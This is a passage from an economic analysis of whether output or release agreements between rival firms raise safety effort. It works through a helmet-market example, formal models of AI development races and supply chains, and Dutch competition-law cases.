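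An output agreement raises those values to 4.5 and 3.375. If the programme costs 3.2, each firm now pays for it regardless of what it expects the other to do, so the bad equilibrium, in which neither pays, disappears. If it costs 3.5, both equilibria remain. A safety agreement would solve the problem at either cost, and it would need little enforcement because neither firm gains by dropping the programme while the other keeps it. The firms' safety efforts are strategic complements, meaning that each firm gains more from its own effort when the other also makes one. The "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for could therefore happen here without spillovers to the rival's product.

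### Harm to outsiders

No arrangement rewards firms for effort that protects only uncompensated strangers, but an agreement can still change how much people use the product. When neither helmet maker tests, setting output jointly cuts supply by 17 per cent compared with quantity competition and by 25 per cent compared with price competition. Harm proportional to use falls by the same percentages, and harm proportional to the square of use falls by 31 and 44 per cent. Harm caused by the release itself does not fall, however few people buy the product.

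The agreement reduces use less if it also leads firms to invest in features that buyers value. In the earlier worked example with r = 2, deployment coordination cut output by 13 per cent after the firms had adjusted their effort. Under the formulas of Schinkel and colleagues, output can even rise when effort is cheap. At γ = 0.5 and r = 0.8, it rises from 0.857 to 0.889 per firm, so an agreement that made the product better for buyers would slightly increase the harm to everyone else.

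Liability can give firms a reason to protect outsiders, but its effect depends on how courts divide the damages. Charreire and Langlais (2020), in *Should environment be a concern for competition policy when firms face environmental liability?*, study firms that jointly cause environmental harm and pay for precautions as a fixed cost. If courts split the damages equally among the firms and multiply them by the right amount, more competition raises total spending on precautions. If courts divide damages by market share, or hold firms liable only for negligence, entry by more firms can lower that spending. Charreire and Langlais see some justification for limiting competition in those cases. Because they vary the number of firms, their results support an agreement among existing firms only by analogy.

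An accident that closes an industry also harms outsiders. In the example with a common accident, the two competing firms would lose 32 between them. If outsiders would lose another 32, the best level of effort, leaving buyers aside, is 0.80, but safety coordination produces only half of that, 0.40.

### Which ranking applies

Where effort prevents the loss of future profit, which of the two rankings holds depends on two quantities. Let w be the weight of the rival's effort in a firm's chance of keeping its profit, and 1 − w the weight of its own. When w is 0, an accident harms only the firm that has it. When w is 0.5, each firm's chance depends equally on both firms' efforts, as in the common accident.

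A firm that chooses effort separately counts only the part 1 − w, so safety coordination multiplies effort by 1/(1 − w). Deployment coordination multiplies it by the ratio of joint profit to competitive profit. Safety coordination therefore produces more effort if

w > 1 − (competitive profit / joint profit)

The table applies this extension of the example to the linear demand used for the helmets.

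| γ | Lowest w that favours safety coordination, quantity competition | Lowest w that favours safety coordination, price competition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | None up to 0.5 |

Under quantity competition, even a small shared risk favours an agreement on safety. Price competition between close substitutes destroys so much profit that restoring it raises effort more than sharing the benefits of care does. For a fully common accident, the switch comes at γ = 0.83. All these thresholds are higher if a surviving firm picks up its rival's customers.

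Someone judging an agreement can look for evidence on both quantities. Profit margins before the agreement indicate how much the firms already have to lose. The best guide to the shared risk is whether, after an earlier accident, customers moved their business to the other firms or customers and regulators turned against the whole industry.

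## Models of AI developers: release races and supply chains

In the models discussed so far, safety effort costs firms money. In most formal models of AI development, it slows them down, and the developer that finishes first wins a large prize. An agreement about release can raise safety effort by removing the penalty for being slow, even if a safer product earns nothing extra.

### Races in which safety costs time

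*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early formal statement of this idea. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins the race. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

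Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all n teams choose the same s. A team that lowers its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. But if it does win, which happens with probability 1/n, its AI is less likely to succeed, and this costs it ε/n. The two effects balance at

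s = μ/(en)

or at complete precautions if this formula gives more than 1. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, so a disaster is as likely as not. Five teams choose 0.2. If the enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, both take complete precautions.

The model contains no agreement, but its derivation implies that every team would choose complete safety (s = 1) if the teams settled in advance who would release first, or shared the prize so that e was zero, because cutting precautions would no longer gain them anything. An agreement on release therefore reduces what a team loses by taking precautions, whereas the agreement on output in Schinkel and Spiegel's model raises the return to effort. The jump to complete safety depends on the assumption that precautions have no downside except a worse place in the race. If they also cost money, a team might choose a level well below 1,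 because there is only a 1/n chance that its own system is the one that matters.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a budget instead of a score. Firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work, divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of them into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to have negative value. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

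Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, and that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. The firms' efforts are then strategic complements, unlike the helmet makers'.

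If a firm can use its resources only for speed and safety, an agreement about how much it spends on speed also determines how much it spends on safety. A firm with ten engineers that promises to use only four of them on speed must put the other six on safety. The assumption therefore settles in advance how an agreement about one affects the other. A real developer could instead dismiss the six engineers, move them to marketing, or have them prepare for a faster start when the agreement ends.

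The limited laboratory evidence on races suggests that people respond to a rival's carelessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe one, which took them one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but they increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

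Planned tests found no support for a difference in behaviour between the two higher risk levels, or for the idea that people's attitudes to risk predicted their choices. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, an opponent's unsafe move multiplied the odds that a player would make an unsafe move in the next round by about 1.8 in the fullest regression. Being ahead tended to make players more careful. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and every pair faced the same degree of competition, so the experiment does not test what happens when an agreement removes the race.

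### Two firms that can slow down

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms can change their speed at any moment and respond to each other. Firm 1's capability A₁ and firm 2's capability A₂ each grow at a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. A safety threshold X, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, grows at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. D is the distance of the more capable firm above the threshold. The hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, is

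λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

The constant λ₀ allows the risk to jump as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. The function φ starts at zero and never falls as the distance grows, and its slope never increases. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, as the common accident did in the earlier example. Capabilities already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up.

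Before any disaster, firm 1 earns profit at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂) and firm 2 at the rate exp(αA₂ − βA₁). A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. Development costs nothing. The firms discount future profit at a rate ρ greater than α − β.

The hazard at which restraint becomes worthwhile is easiest to find if the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold and both firms are exactly at the threshold. A firm that slows from speed 1 to speed g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows too, the firm regains (1 − g)β because the rival is no longer pulling customers away as fast. Both firms also avoid the hazard λ by staying at the threshold. Joint restraint is therefore worthwhile if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). If the rival always races,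 a firm that can avoid the hazard for a while by slowing alone gains from doing so only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

| Hazard | What firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race; they cannot sustain permanent pacing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either race or pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pace; permanent racing is not an equilibrium |

When the hazard varies with distance, λ in the table becomes the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. The table covers equilibria in which firms react only to current capabilities and the current threshold. If firms can also react to past conduct, low risk still forces permanent racing, provided they discount the future heavily enough.

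With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and ρ = 3, the values in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm's future is worth 0.400 times its current rate of profit if both firms pace and 0.345 times if both race. Racing is still an equilibrium. Against a rival that never slows, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 by racing at once, but 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing.

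An agreement to pace would therefore help the firms most when the hazard is between the two cutoffs, where it could move them from the worse equilibrium to the better one. Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing. The public might still want them to pace, because the firms count only their own lost profit, not the harm to others.

The agreement also has to start early. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, firms that are level with each other would rather pause than race only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold, a distance two racing firms cover in an eighth of a unit of time. Beyond that, safety would take so long to catch up that they would do better to keep racing, even though the risk continues.

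Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. At g = 0.9, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2. But if the hazard rises in proportion to D, racing remains an equilibrium when the slope is low enough, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

AI developers use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. A new capability earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after the lag.

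A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond. If the rival then races too, the lead never disappears, because both firms are moving at full speed. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.345 when there is almost no lag, 0.395 when the lag is 0.5, and 0.410 when it is 1. Pacing is worth 0.400 at every lag, so the firms can sustain it only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, that limit falls to about 0.09. The units of time are arbitrary, so these limits can't be converted into months, but they show how sharply the tolerable lag changes with the hazard.

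The lag matters only in the middle range of risk. Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain pacing however short the lag is, and above the upper cutoff they can sustain it however long the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding an outside evaluator in a company could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress before deployment.

Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about openness. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if everyone knows everything. If the second team is behind by Δ, it can win only by taking precautions below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. This is worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets s at Δ/e. A close race is dangerous because Δ is small and the leader therefore takes few precautions.

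The two results differ because the firms use information about their rivals for different purposes. A team that chooses once can use it only to work out how much safety it has to give up, while a firm that can respond later can use it to punish cheating, and the prospect of punishment deters the rival. Openness about capabilities is therefore most useful alongside an agreement or an expectation of restraint, and could do harm without either. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also examine uncertainty about rivals' capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh note that this uncertainty can affect how much rivals invest in safety when their capabilities differ.

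Release timing also matters to a developer with no rivals. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model one laboratory whose AI helps both attackers and defenders. If both get the AI at the same time, the defenders may gain no advantage. Releasing it to defenders first gives them a head start, which the laboratory weighs against the downside of waiting. The laboratory does not choose its safety effort in this model, and the benefit comes entirely from the order of access. An agreement that delayed release to attackers and defenders alike would therefore not provide it.

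### Whether pacing would raise investment in safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progresses at speed g whatever the firms do. Firms coordinate on the speed of development, and none can pay to move the threshold. The model shows when firms hold back, but not whether holding back would lead them to invest more in safety.

A small extension indicates why the answer is uncertain. Suppose someone could permanently raise g by a small amount while both firms are at the threshold. Firms that pace would gain because they could grow faster without risk, and firms that race would gain because they would exceed the threshold by less at every later date. The table gives each firm's gain per unit of g, as a multiple of its current rate of profit, with α = 2, β = 1 and ρ = 3. Both racing and pacing are equilibria in all three cases.

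| Hazard above the threshold | Safety speed g | Gain if both race | Gain if both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 at any distance | 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 6.41 times the distance | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4 times the distance | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

If the hazard is constant above the threshold, racing firms gain nothing from faster safety progress because they are above the threshold either way. An agreement to pace then gives them a reason to invest in safety. If risk instead grows with distance above the threshold and safety already advances quickly, racing firms gain more from further progress than pacing firms do, so an agreement to pace would weaken their reason to invest. Whether pacing encourages or discourages safety investment thus depends on how risk increases beyond the threshold, which is hard to measure.

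A higher threshold protects both firms, so each would also count only its own half of the total gain. This is the case of complete spillovers, in which firms make more effort if they choose it jointly than if they choose it separately. An agreement on pace alone would not close that gap.

### One provider and several competing firms

Safety effort is a choice in models of the AI supply chain, where one company trains a model and others build products on it. In Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a single provider offers a large language model to several firms that compete with each other. One of the paper's examples is a group of travel agencies that use the model to answer customers. It may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. The moves come in this order:

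1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, measured as n units of data.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety data of its own to add, kᵢ.
4. The firms compete by choosing their outputs.

A firm's cost per unit sold, including the expected cost of accidents, is

cᵢ = a + b/Nᵢʰ, where Nᵢ = kᵢ + nᵗ

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect training, and h measures how quickly more data reduces that penalty. The exponent t is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a firm than data about its own customers. This form follows neural scaling laws, the observed pattern in which a model's errors fall as a power of the amount of training data.

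Let K be the profit a firm gains when its unit cost falls by one unit, and let ℓ be the price of a unit of its own data. The firm adds data until the last unit saves as much as it costs, so that its total reaches

N = (hbK/ℓ)^(1/(1 + h))

If the provider's training already supplies that much, the firm adds nothing. Otherwise, the firm makes up the difference, so more work by the provider displaces work by the firms but never lowers the total.

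Tsoy compares this with the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit. With m firms, K exceeds the value that the industry as a whole would use by the factor

[2 + γ(m − 2)]/(2 − γ)

which is above 1 whenever the products are substitutes. With h = 1 and γ = 0.5, two firms collect 15 per cent more safety data than would be best for the industry, and five firms collect 53 per cent more. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, and it ignores what they lose. Economists call this the business-stealing motive.

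It also explains why safety coordination lowers effort in Schinkel and Spiegel's ranking. Tsoy's firms face the same demand as the helmet makers. With two firms, K is proportional to the linear model's M without coordination, and the industry's preferred value is proportional to the model's M under safety coordination. Rivals that agreed on how much safety data to collect would therefore collect less.

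Firms can invest more in safety than is best for the industry without investing too much overall. Tsoy also calculates the level that maximises combined profits and consumer benefit, and firms exceed it only if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2. This never happens with two firms, and at γ = 0.5 it takes at least eight. The measure leaves out the direct harm to consumers from accidents, so the best level for society may be higher.

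More competition can reduce safety. When there are more firms, each sells less and so gains less from a lower unit cost. At γ = 0.5 and h = 1, a firm with four rivals aims for about 17 per cent less total safety data than a firm with one rival.

The provider pays for its training before it bargains, and the fee gives it only a share φ of what access is worth to each firm. If the firms still add their own data and pay a fixed subscription on top of the running costs, the provider's investment is φ^(1/(1 − t)) of the level that would maximise industry profit, or a quarter of that level when φ = 0.5 and t = 0.5. The firms would be willing as a group to pay for more investment, but they can't because each bargains separately. Fees per token, the unit of text by which providers often charge, lower the provider's investment further.

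The shortfall is likely but not certain. If the provider trains so extensively that the firms add nothing, the provider can invest more than would maximise industry profit, because it earns a share of each firm's gain from taking customers from rivals. With subscription fees, this requires φ to exceed (2 − γ)/[2 + γ(m − 2)], which is 0.43 for five firms at γ = 0.5.

All these results assume identical firms, a model whose use is profitable for everyone, and cost differences too small to drive any firm out of the market. Tsoy also limits the results to lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice. The expected cost of these errors rises with use and falls smoothly with more data. A disaster that ends the whole industry's profits does not fit this cost function, because one firm's care would then protect its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's firms do face catastrophe but, unlike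 Tsoy's, do not choose their safety effort.

### How a weak minimum can lower safety

Companies in a supply chain can also leave safety to each other. In the simplest model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a generalist and a specialist first agree on how to share revenue. The generalist then builds an AI model with safety level x₀, and the specialist raises that level to x₁. Revenue is proportional to x₁, and each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds.

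Suppose a generalist develops a product to safety level x₀ at a cost of x₀², and a specialist then raises its safety to x₁ at a cost of (x₁ − x₀)². Revenue equals x₁, and the two companies split it equally. With no regulation, each adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.50 and each earns 0.1875. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49, final safety falls to 0.49, even though the product already exceeded that minimum. The generalist can now add nothing and rely on the specialist to comply. The specialist adds the full 0.49 and its profit falls to 0.0049, while the generalist's rises to 0.245.

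In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this form in which both companies receive part of the revenue has a minimum that lowers safety (Theorem 3.1). A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot lower safety.

Regulating both companies can make both better off. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, each earns 0.25 and safety doubles. These levels maximise their combined profit, but the companies could not commit to them without enforcement, because the specialist would do less once the generalist had done its part. An agreement between a supplier and its customer works differently from one between rivals because each company's effort raises the other's revenue, so they make more effort when they choose it jointly.

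Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy does not find that a weak minimum backfires. A requirement on the firms' products changes nothing if they already meet it, and a stricter one never lowers the provider's investment, although a very strict one could make firms give up the provider's model. Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues assume stylised quadratic costs and do not directly model downstream competition and bargaining.

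The timing of the bargain alone appears to be enough to change how much the upstream developer invests. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the generalist's share is fixed before anyone invests, so it can leave costs to the specialist and still collect half the revenue. Tsoy's provider bargains after investing. If it has invested little, the firms have to invest more themselves, so the model is worth less to them and the fee falls.

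Suppose the companies in the example keep their quadratic costs but bargain over a fixed fee after the generalist has invested, splitting the gain equally. The generalist then adds 0.25, the specialist adds 0.5, and safety is 0.75. No minimum below 0.75 reduces safety. A low minimum is therefore more dangerous where long-term contracts fix revenue shares in advance than where companies negotiate access to a finished model.

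### An output agreement inside an AI model

| Model | What firms could coordinate | Is safety effort a choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Who finishes first, or how to share the prize | Yes, at the cost of speed |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The division of resources between speed and safety | Yes, but it is tied to the choice of speed |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The speed of development | No |
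| Landolt and colleagues | Nothing, because there is only one laboratory | No |
| Tsoy | Safety investment and access fees | Yes, for the provider and the firms |
| Laufer and colleagues | Safety levels at two stages of the supply chain | Yes, for both companies |

None of these models includes deployment coordination. No published model seems to apply it to AI safety effort, though one may exist in this fast-growing literature. Work by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci is a candidate, since it is motivated by the concern that fierce competition leads AI companies to put market leadership ahead of safety.

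Tsoy's model can include such an agreement with little change, because its last two stages match the linear model. Suppose two firms that use the same AI provider choose their safety data separately but set output jointly, and each keeps the profit on its own product. K then becomes proportional to the M of deployment coordination. The table shows how each arrangement changes the total safety data behind a firm's product relative to no coordination, assuming that h = 1, the provider's training stays the same, and the firms still add their own data.

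| Arrangement between the two firms | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment coordination | +8% | +30% |
| Full coordination | −12% | −18% |
| Safety coordination | −13% | −21% |

The ranking is the same as before, but the changes are smaller than in the helmet market because each additional unit of data reduces accidents by less than the previous one.

The firms in this calculation, such as the travel agencies, are customers of an AI laboratory, while the agreements now under discussion are between laboratories. Tsoy's main model has only one laboratory. If there were a second, customers could switch between them, which would probably reduce the share of the gains from safety that each laboratory could collect in fees. Each laboratory would also have a reason to use safety to win the other's customers. An agreement on release between the two would affect both incentives, and its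 net effect on safety effort would depend on which incentive changed more.

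## Whether firms would sign and keep the agreement, and whether users gain

An agreement on output can raise safety effort only if firms want it and keep to it. Fershtman and Gandal gave the main reason to doubt that they would: collusion in the product market makes firms compete harder in other ways, and the extra spending can exceed what they gain from higher prices.

Their capacity model is an extreme case. When capacity costs 0.1 per unit, two firms that agree on price earn 0.0625 each, compared with 0.09 each if they compete. Their profit under the agreement is the same whatever capacity costs, because each firm spends half its sales revenue trying to win a larger share.

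### What each arrangement earns the firms

The next table returns to the worked example, with A = 1, γ = 0.5 and r = 2.

| Arrangement | Effort per firm | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full coordination | 0.200 | 0.2000 | 0.240 |
| Safety coordination | 0.190 | 0.1905 | 0.340 |
| Deployment coordination | 0.333 | 0.1852 | 0.296 |
| No coordination | 0.271 | 0.1850 | 0.388 |

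Multiplying the profits by 8,100 converts them to thousands of euros for the helmet makers. Each maker earns about €1.5 million without an agreement. An agreement on output would add about €1,500, which might not cover the legal fees. The two agreements that lower effort would add more, €44,000 for one on testing and about €121,000 for one on both testing and output.

As Steen and Sørgard note, firms that collude only on effort, at the first stage, do at least as well as firms that compete, since they could always agree on the levels they would have chosen separately. *Corporate social responsibility by joint agreement* describes a different argument from supporters of such agreements, that a company acting responsibly on its own puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. This disadvantage does not arise in the linear model without spillovers, where a lone investor gains customers. It arises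 only if rivals share the benefits of the effort, or if the effort costs more than buyers will pay for it. In *Sustainability and Competition Policy*, Schinkel (2023) takes the argument seriously only if each firm would gain too little from acting alone and collaboration would actually lead firms to act.

The form of competition also changes what firms prefer. If the helmet makers would otherwise compete on price, each earns 0.167 with no coordination, 0.174 under safety coordination and 0.185 under deployment coordination. They then have a reason to sign an agreement about release, because they have more lost profit to recover when they compete on price.

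Under quantity competition, the agreements that raise effort most are the hardest to sell to firms. The table keeps r at 2.

| γ | Change in effort under deployment coordination | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +4% | +1% |
| 0.5 | +23% | +0.1% |
| 0.75 | +107% | −74% |

Doubling effort at γ = 0.75 would therefore cost the firms about three quarters of their profit. The agreement becomes attractive again when effort is more expensive, because firms then have less scope to outspend each other. Schinkel and colleagues find that at γ = 0.5 the agreement is profitable only if r is above 1.975, so it is barely profitable in the worked example. At γ = 0.75, r must exceed about 8.7 by the same formulas. The agreement then raises effort by about 75 per cent, but only from 0.051 to 0.089. Close rivals may sign an agreement that raises their effort by a large percentage, but only where safety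 is so expensive that they do little of it.

### Signing after the money is spent

Schinkel and colleagues conclude that firms will not voluntarily form an unprofitable agreement, which follows if firms decide whether to form it before they invest. Steen and Sørgard point out that once firms have invested, agreeing on price is always profitable if they can sustain the agreement. A promise not to collude later is therefore not credible unless something binds the firms to it.

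Suppose two helmet makers with γ = 0.75 and r = 2 expect to agree on output in spring. Each adds €50 of value in winter. By spring they have already spent the money on this, and each earns about €208,000 more by agreeing than by competing, so they sign. Each ends the year with €300,000. If an output agreement had been impossible, each would have earned about €1,140,000.

A ban on output agreements can thus protect firms, which might otherwise be tempted later to sign one that none of them would have chosen at the outset. If an authority instead accepts only agreements signed before firms invest, firms will turn down the unprofitable ones, including some that would have raised effort most.

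### What buyers get

Buyers' surplus depends only on how much firms sell, because at a given output, effort that makes the product worth more to buyers raises its price by the same amount. When each firm sells q, the surplus is (1 + γ)q².

Whether buyers gain therefore depends on two opposing effects. In the worked example, each helmet maker supplies about 45,800 helmets without an agreement. With an agreement, each would supply about 38,100 if effort stayed the same. The extra effort makes helmets more attractive and raises supply to 40,000, which is still too few for buyers to break even.

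Schinkel and Spiegel work out when the second effect is larger (Proposition 2). Buyers gain from deployment coordination if

r < (4 − 2γ + γ²) / [2(1 − γ)(4 − γ²)]

Buyers always lose from safety coordination when there are no spillovers, and full coordination is always the worst arrangement for them. Deployment coordination can be better for them than safety coordination even when it is worse than no agreement. At γ = 0.5, this requires r to be below 1.4.

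Since the 2017 article assumes that r is at least 1, its condition can hold only for fairly close substitutes. The article gives the minimum γ as 0.5567, but its own formula gives 0.5667. The follow-up adds an upper limit of γ = 0.7486, above which buyers would gain only if effort cost so little that firms could not earn a profit at the predicted level. That leaves γ between about 0.57 and 0.75 when r is at least 1.

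Even there, firms would not want the agreement. Schinkel and colleagues prove that whenever deployment coordination benefits buyers in this model, firms earn less than they would without it. They used computer algebra to determine the sign of the final expression. The table shows a case with γ = 0.7 and r = 1.42.

| | No coordination | Deployment coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per firm | 0.423 | 0.814 |
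| Output per firm | 0.527 | 0.534 |
| Profit per firm | 0.151 | 0.013 |
| Buyers' surplus | 0.472 | 0.484 |

Buyers gain 0.012 in total and the firms lose 0.275, about 23 times as much. The agreement raises effort enough to restore output only when effort costs the firms little, and in that case they spend nearly all their profit competing through it. If the firms would compete on price without the agreement, buyers start with a better deal, so it is harder for the agreement to make them better off. At γ = 0.7, they then lose from the agreement at every r for which the model has a solution.

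An agreement among more firms is worse for buyers. According to Schinkel and colleagues, the 2021 version of *Corporate social responsibility by joint agreement* shows that an output agreement among more than two firms always harms buyers, because the cut in output outweighs the benefit of higher effort. In the linear model with three firms, this holds whenever r is at least 1. With a third helmet maker in the worked example, an agreement among all three reduces output by 19 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for two. It also lowers each maker's profit from 0.116 to 0.111, so the small gain from signing disappears.

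Schinkel and colleagues note that in Brod and Shivakumar's model, both buyers and firms can gain if spillovers are large enough. Zhao (2011), in *Advantageous Semi-Collusion Revisited*, objects that calculation errors undermine the main propositions of Brod and Shivakumar's article. However, the possibility that both gain does not depend on those propositions, because it also appears in the linear model. With γ = 0.6, r = 1.05 and a spillover of one half, deployment coordination raises output from 0.790 to 0.809 per firm and profit from 0.365 to 0.458. An authority seeking an agreement that everyone in the market would accept should look for spillovers as well as close competition.

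Without spillovers, *Corporate social responsibility by joint agreement* finds that output agreements lower the total welfare of firms and buyers, and that a higher mandatory standard under competition always does better. In the worked example, a regulator that knew the right level of effort could require 0.333 from both makers and leave them to compete. Compared with deployment coordination, buyers would get the same safety and 44 per cent more surplus, while each firm's profit would fall to 0.173.

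Benefits to outsiders can justify an output agreement even if buyers lose more than firms gain. In the helmet example, the agreement costs buyers about €740,000 more than it earns the firms, and it raises each maker's effort by €5.59. To offset the net loss, outsiders would have to gain about €66,000 from each extra euro of value that either maker adds. That is more than the buyers of that maker's 40,000 helmets gain from the same euro before any rise in price. The required gain is lower if selling fewer units also reduces harm to outsiders.

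### A condition that buyers be no worse off

In two well-known cases, the Dutch competition authority had to decide whether buyers would gain. In 2013 energy companies planned to close five coal plants, which had about a tenth of the country's generating capacity, under a national energy agreement led by the government. The authority expected electricity prices to rise. It also expected other companies to buy the plants' emission allowances through the European trading system and use them, which would offset much of the fall in carbon dioxide. It concluded that the remaining benefits to Dutch consumers were too small to outweigh the higher prices, even if the whole world gained.

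The second case, in 2015, concerned the "Chicken of Tomorrow", an arrangement among supermarkets, farmers and meat processors to sell chicken raised in better conditions after a public outcry over factory farms. The authority welcomed the aim and accepted that consumers would pay more for such meat. But it found that consumers would not benefit on balance, and it considered the supermarkets' plan to stop selling regular chicken an unnecessary restriction of competition.

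A test of this kind protects buyers, but it can reduce safety. If firms coordinate only their effort, they pass the test only if they make as much effort as they would without an agreement, so the agreement achieves nothing. If they coordinate output and would otherwise sell too little, they have to supply the competitive amount. Because output is then fixed, a better product no longer makes the rival cut its output, so effort in the worked example falls to 0.254, compared with 0.271 without an agreement. The helmet is then worth about €1.50 less to buyers and sells for about €1.50 less, so their surplus is unchanged.

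Firms always gain from this version of the agreement because they sell as much as before but stop spending to push each other back. At γ = 0.75 and r = 2, an unconditional agreement would double effort and cost firms most of their profit, while the conditional one raises profit by 1 per cent and cuts effort by 14 per cent. The condition can therefore make firms willing to sign an agreement they would otherwise refuse, but it can also reverse the agreement's effect on safety.

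The fall in effort depends on the quotas being fixed and equal. Suppose the makers in the worked example had to keep buyers' surplus at its old level but could give the better product a larger share. The makers would then compete for that share, and effort would rise to about 0.348. But profit would fall to 0.177, so firms with a choice would prefer equal quotas. An authority that cares about safety as well as price would have to insist on quotas that respond to effort.

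Schinkel worries that firms will offer as little improvement as possible for the largest price increase, and cites the coal plan as an example. An authority would have to monitor them constantly, with information it is unlikely to have. He also opposes counting benefits to people outside the market, because that lowers the improvement firms must deliver for a given price rise. Haucap and colleagues, whom he quotes, argue that authorities may count such benefits. If a product endangers strangers, leaving out those benefits would ignore the main reason to want more safety, so Schinkel's practical objection about measurement is stronger.

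### Keeping the agreement

Firms with a legal exemption can sign a binding contract. Without an exemption, the agreement holds only if each firm finds it worthwhile to comply. Schinkel and Spiegel examine this second case in an appendix, where the two firms interact every season forever. At the start of each season after the first, the firms must keep their existing effort with probability ρ and can choose new effort with probability 1 − ρ. They pay for their effort every season, whether or not they can change it. If one firm breaks the agreement, both go back to competing.

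For deployment coordination, a firm complies if

π(agree) ≥ (1 − ρδ)π(cheat) + ρδπ(compete)

Here δ is today's value of a euro earned next season, and the three profits are calculated at the effort levels already in place. In the worked example, each helmet maker has added €30 of value and should supply 40,000 helmets. A maker that supplies 50,000 instead earns an extra €100,000 that season. Afterwards it earns €96,000 less each season than it would have under the agreement, until the firms can revise their effort and strike a new deal. Complying pays if ρδ is at least 0.51. If δ is 0.9, effort has to stay fixed for at least 2.3 seasons on average.

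Lock-in matters because the punishment lasts only as long as the firms' current efforts do. If firms could choose new effort every season, cheating would go unpunished. They could instead threaten never to agree on output again, but the makers in the worked example would lose only €1,500 a season without the agreement. If their products were closer substitutes, ending the agreement for good could even raise their profits.

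According to the appendix, the condition surely holds when ρδ is close to 1, because firms could always agree to supply what they would supply as competitors. This is correct for their total profit, and for each firm if their efforts are equal. It is wrong for a firm that has made much less effort than its rival, such as the untested maker in the first helmet example, which would leave the agreement no matter how patient it was. This is a serious gap for any agreement without compensation or a contract, because effort is rewarded only if the firm with the less safe product is willing to give up sales to the safer one.

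Safety coordination needs the opposite condition. Once effort is in place, firms already compete on output, so they can punish a breach only by choosing different effort later. Rearranging the appendix's condition gives

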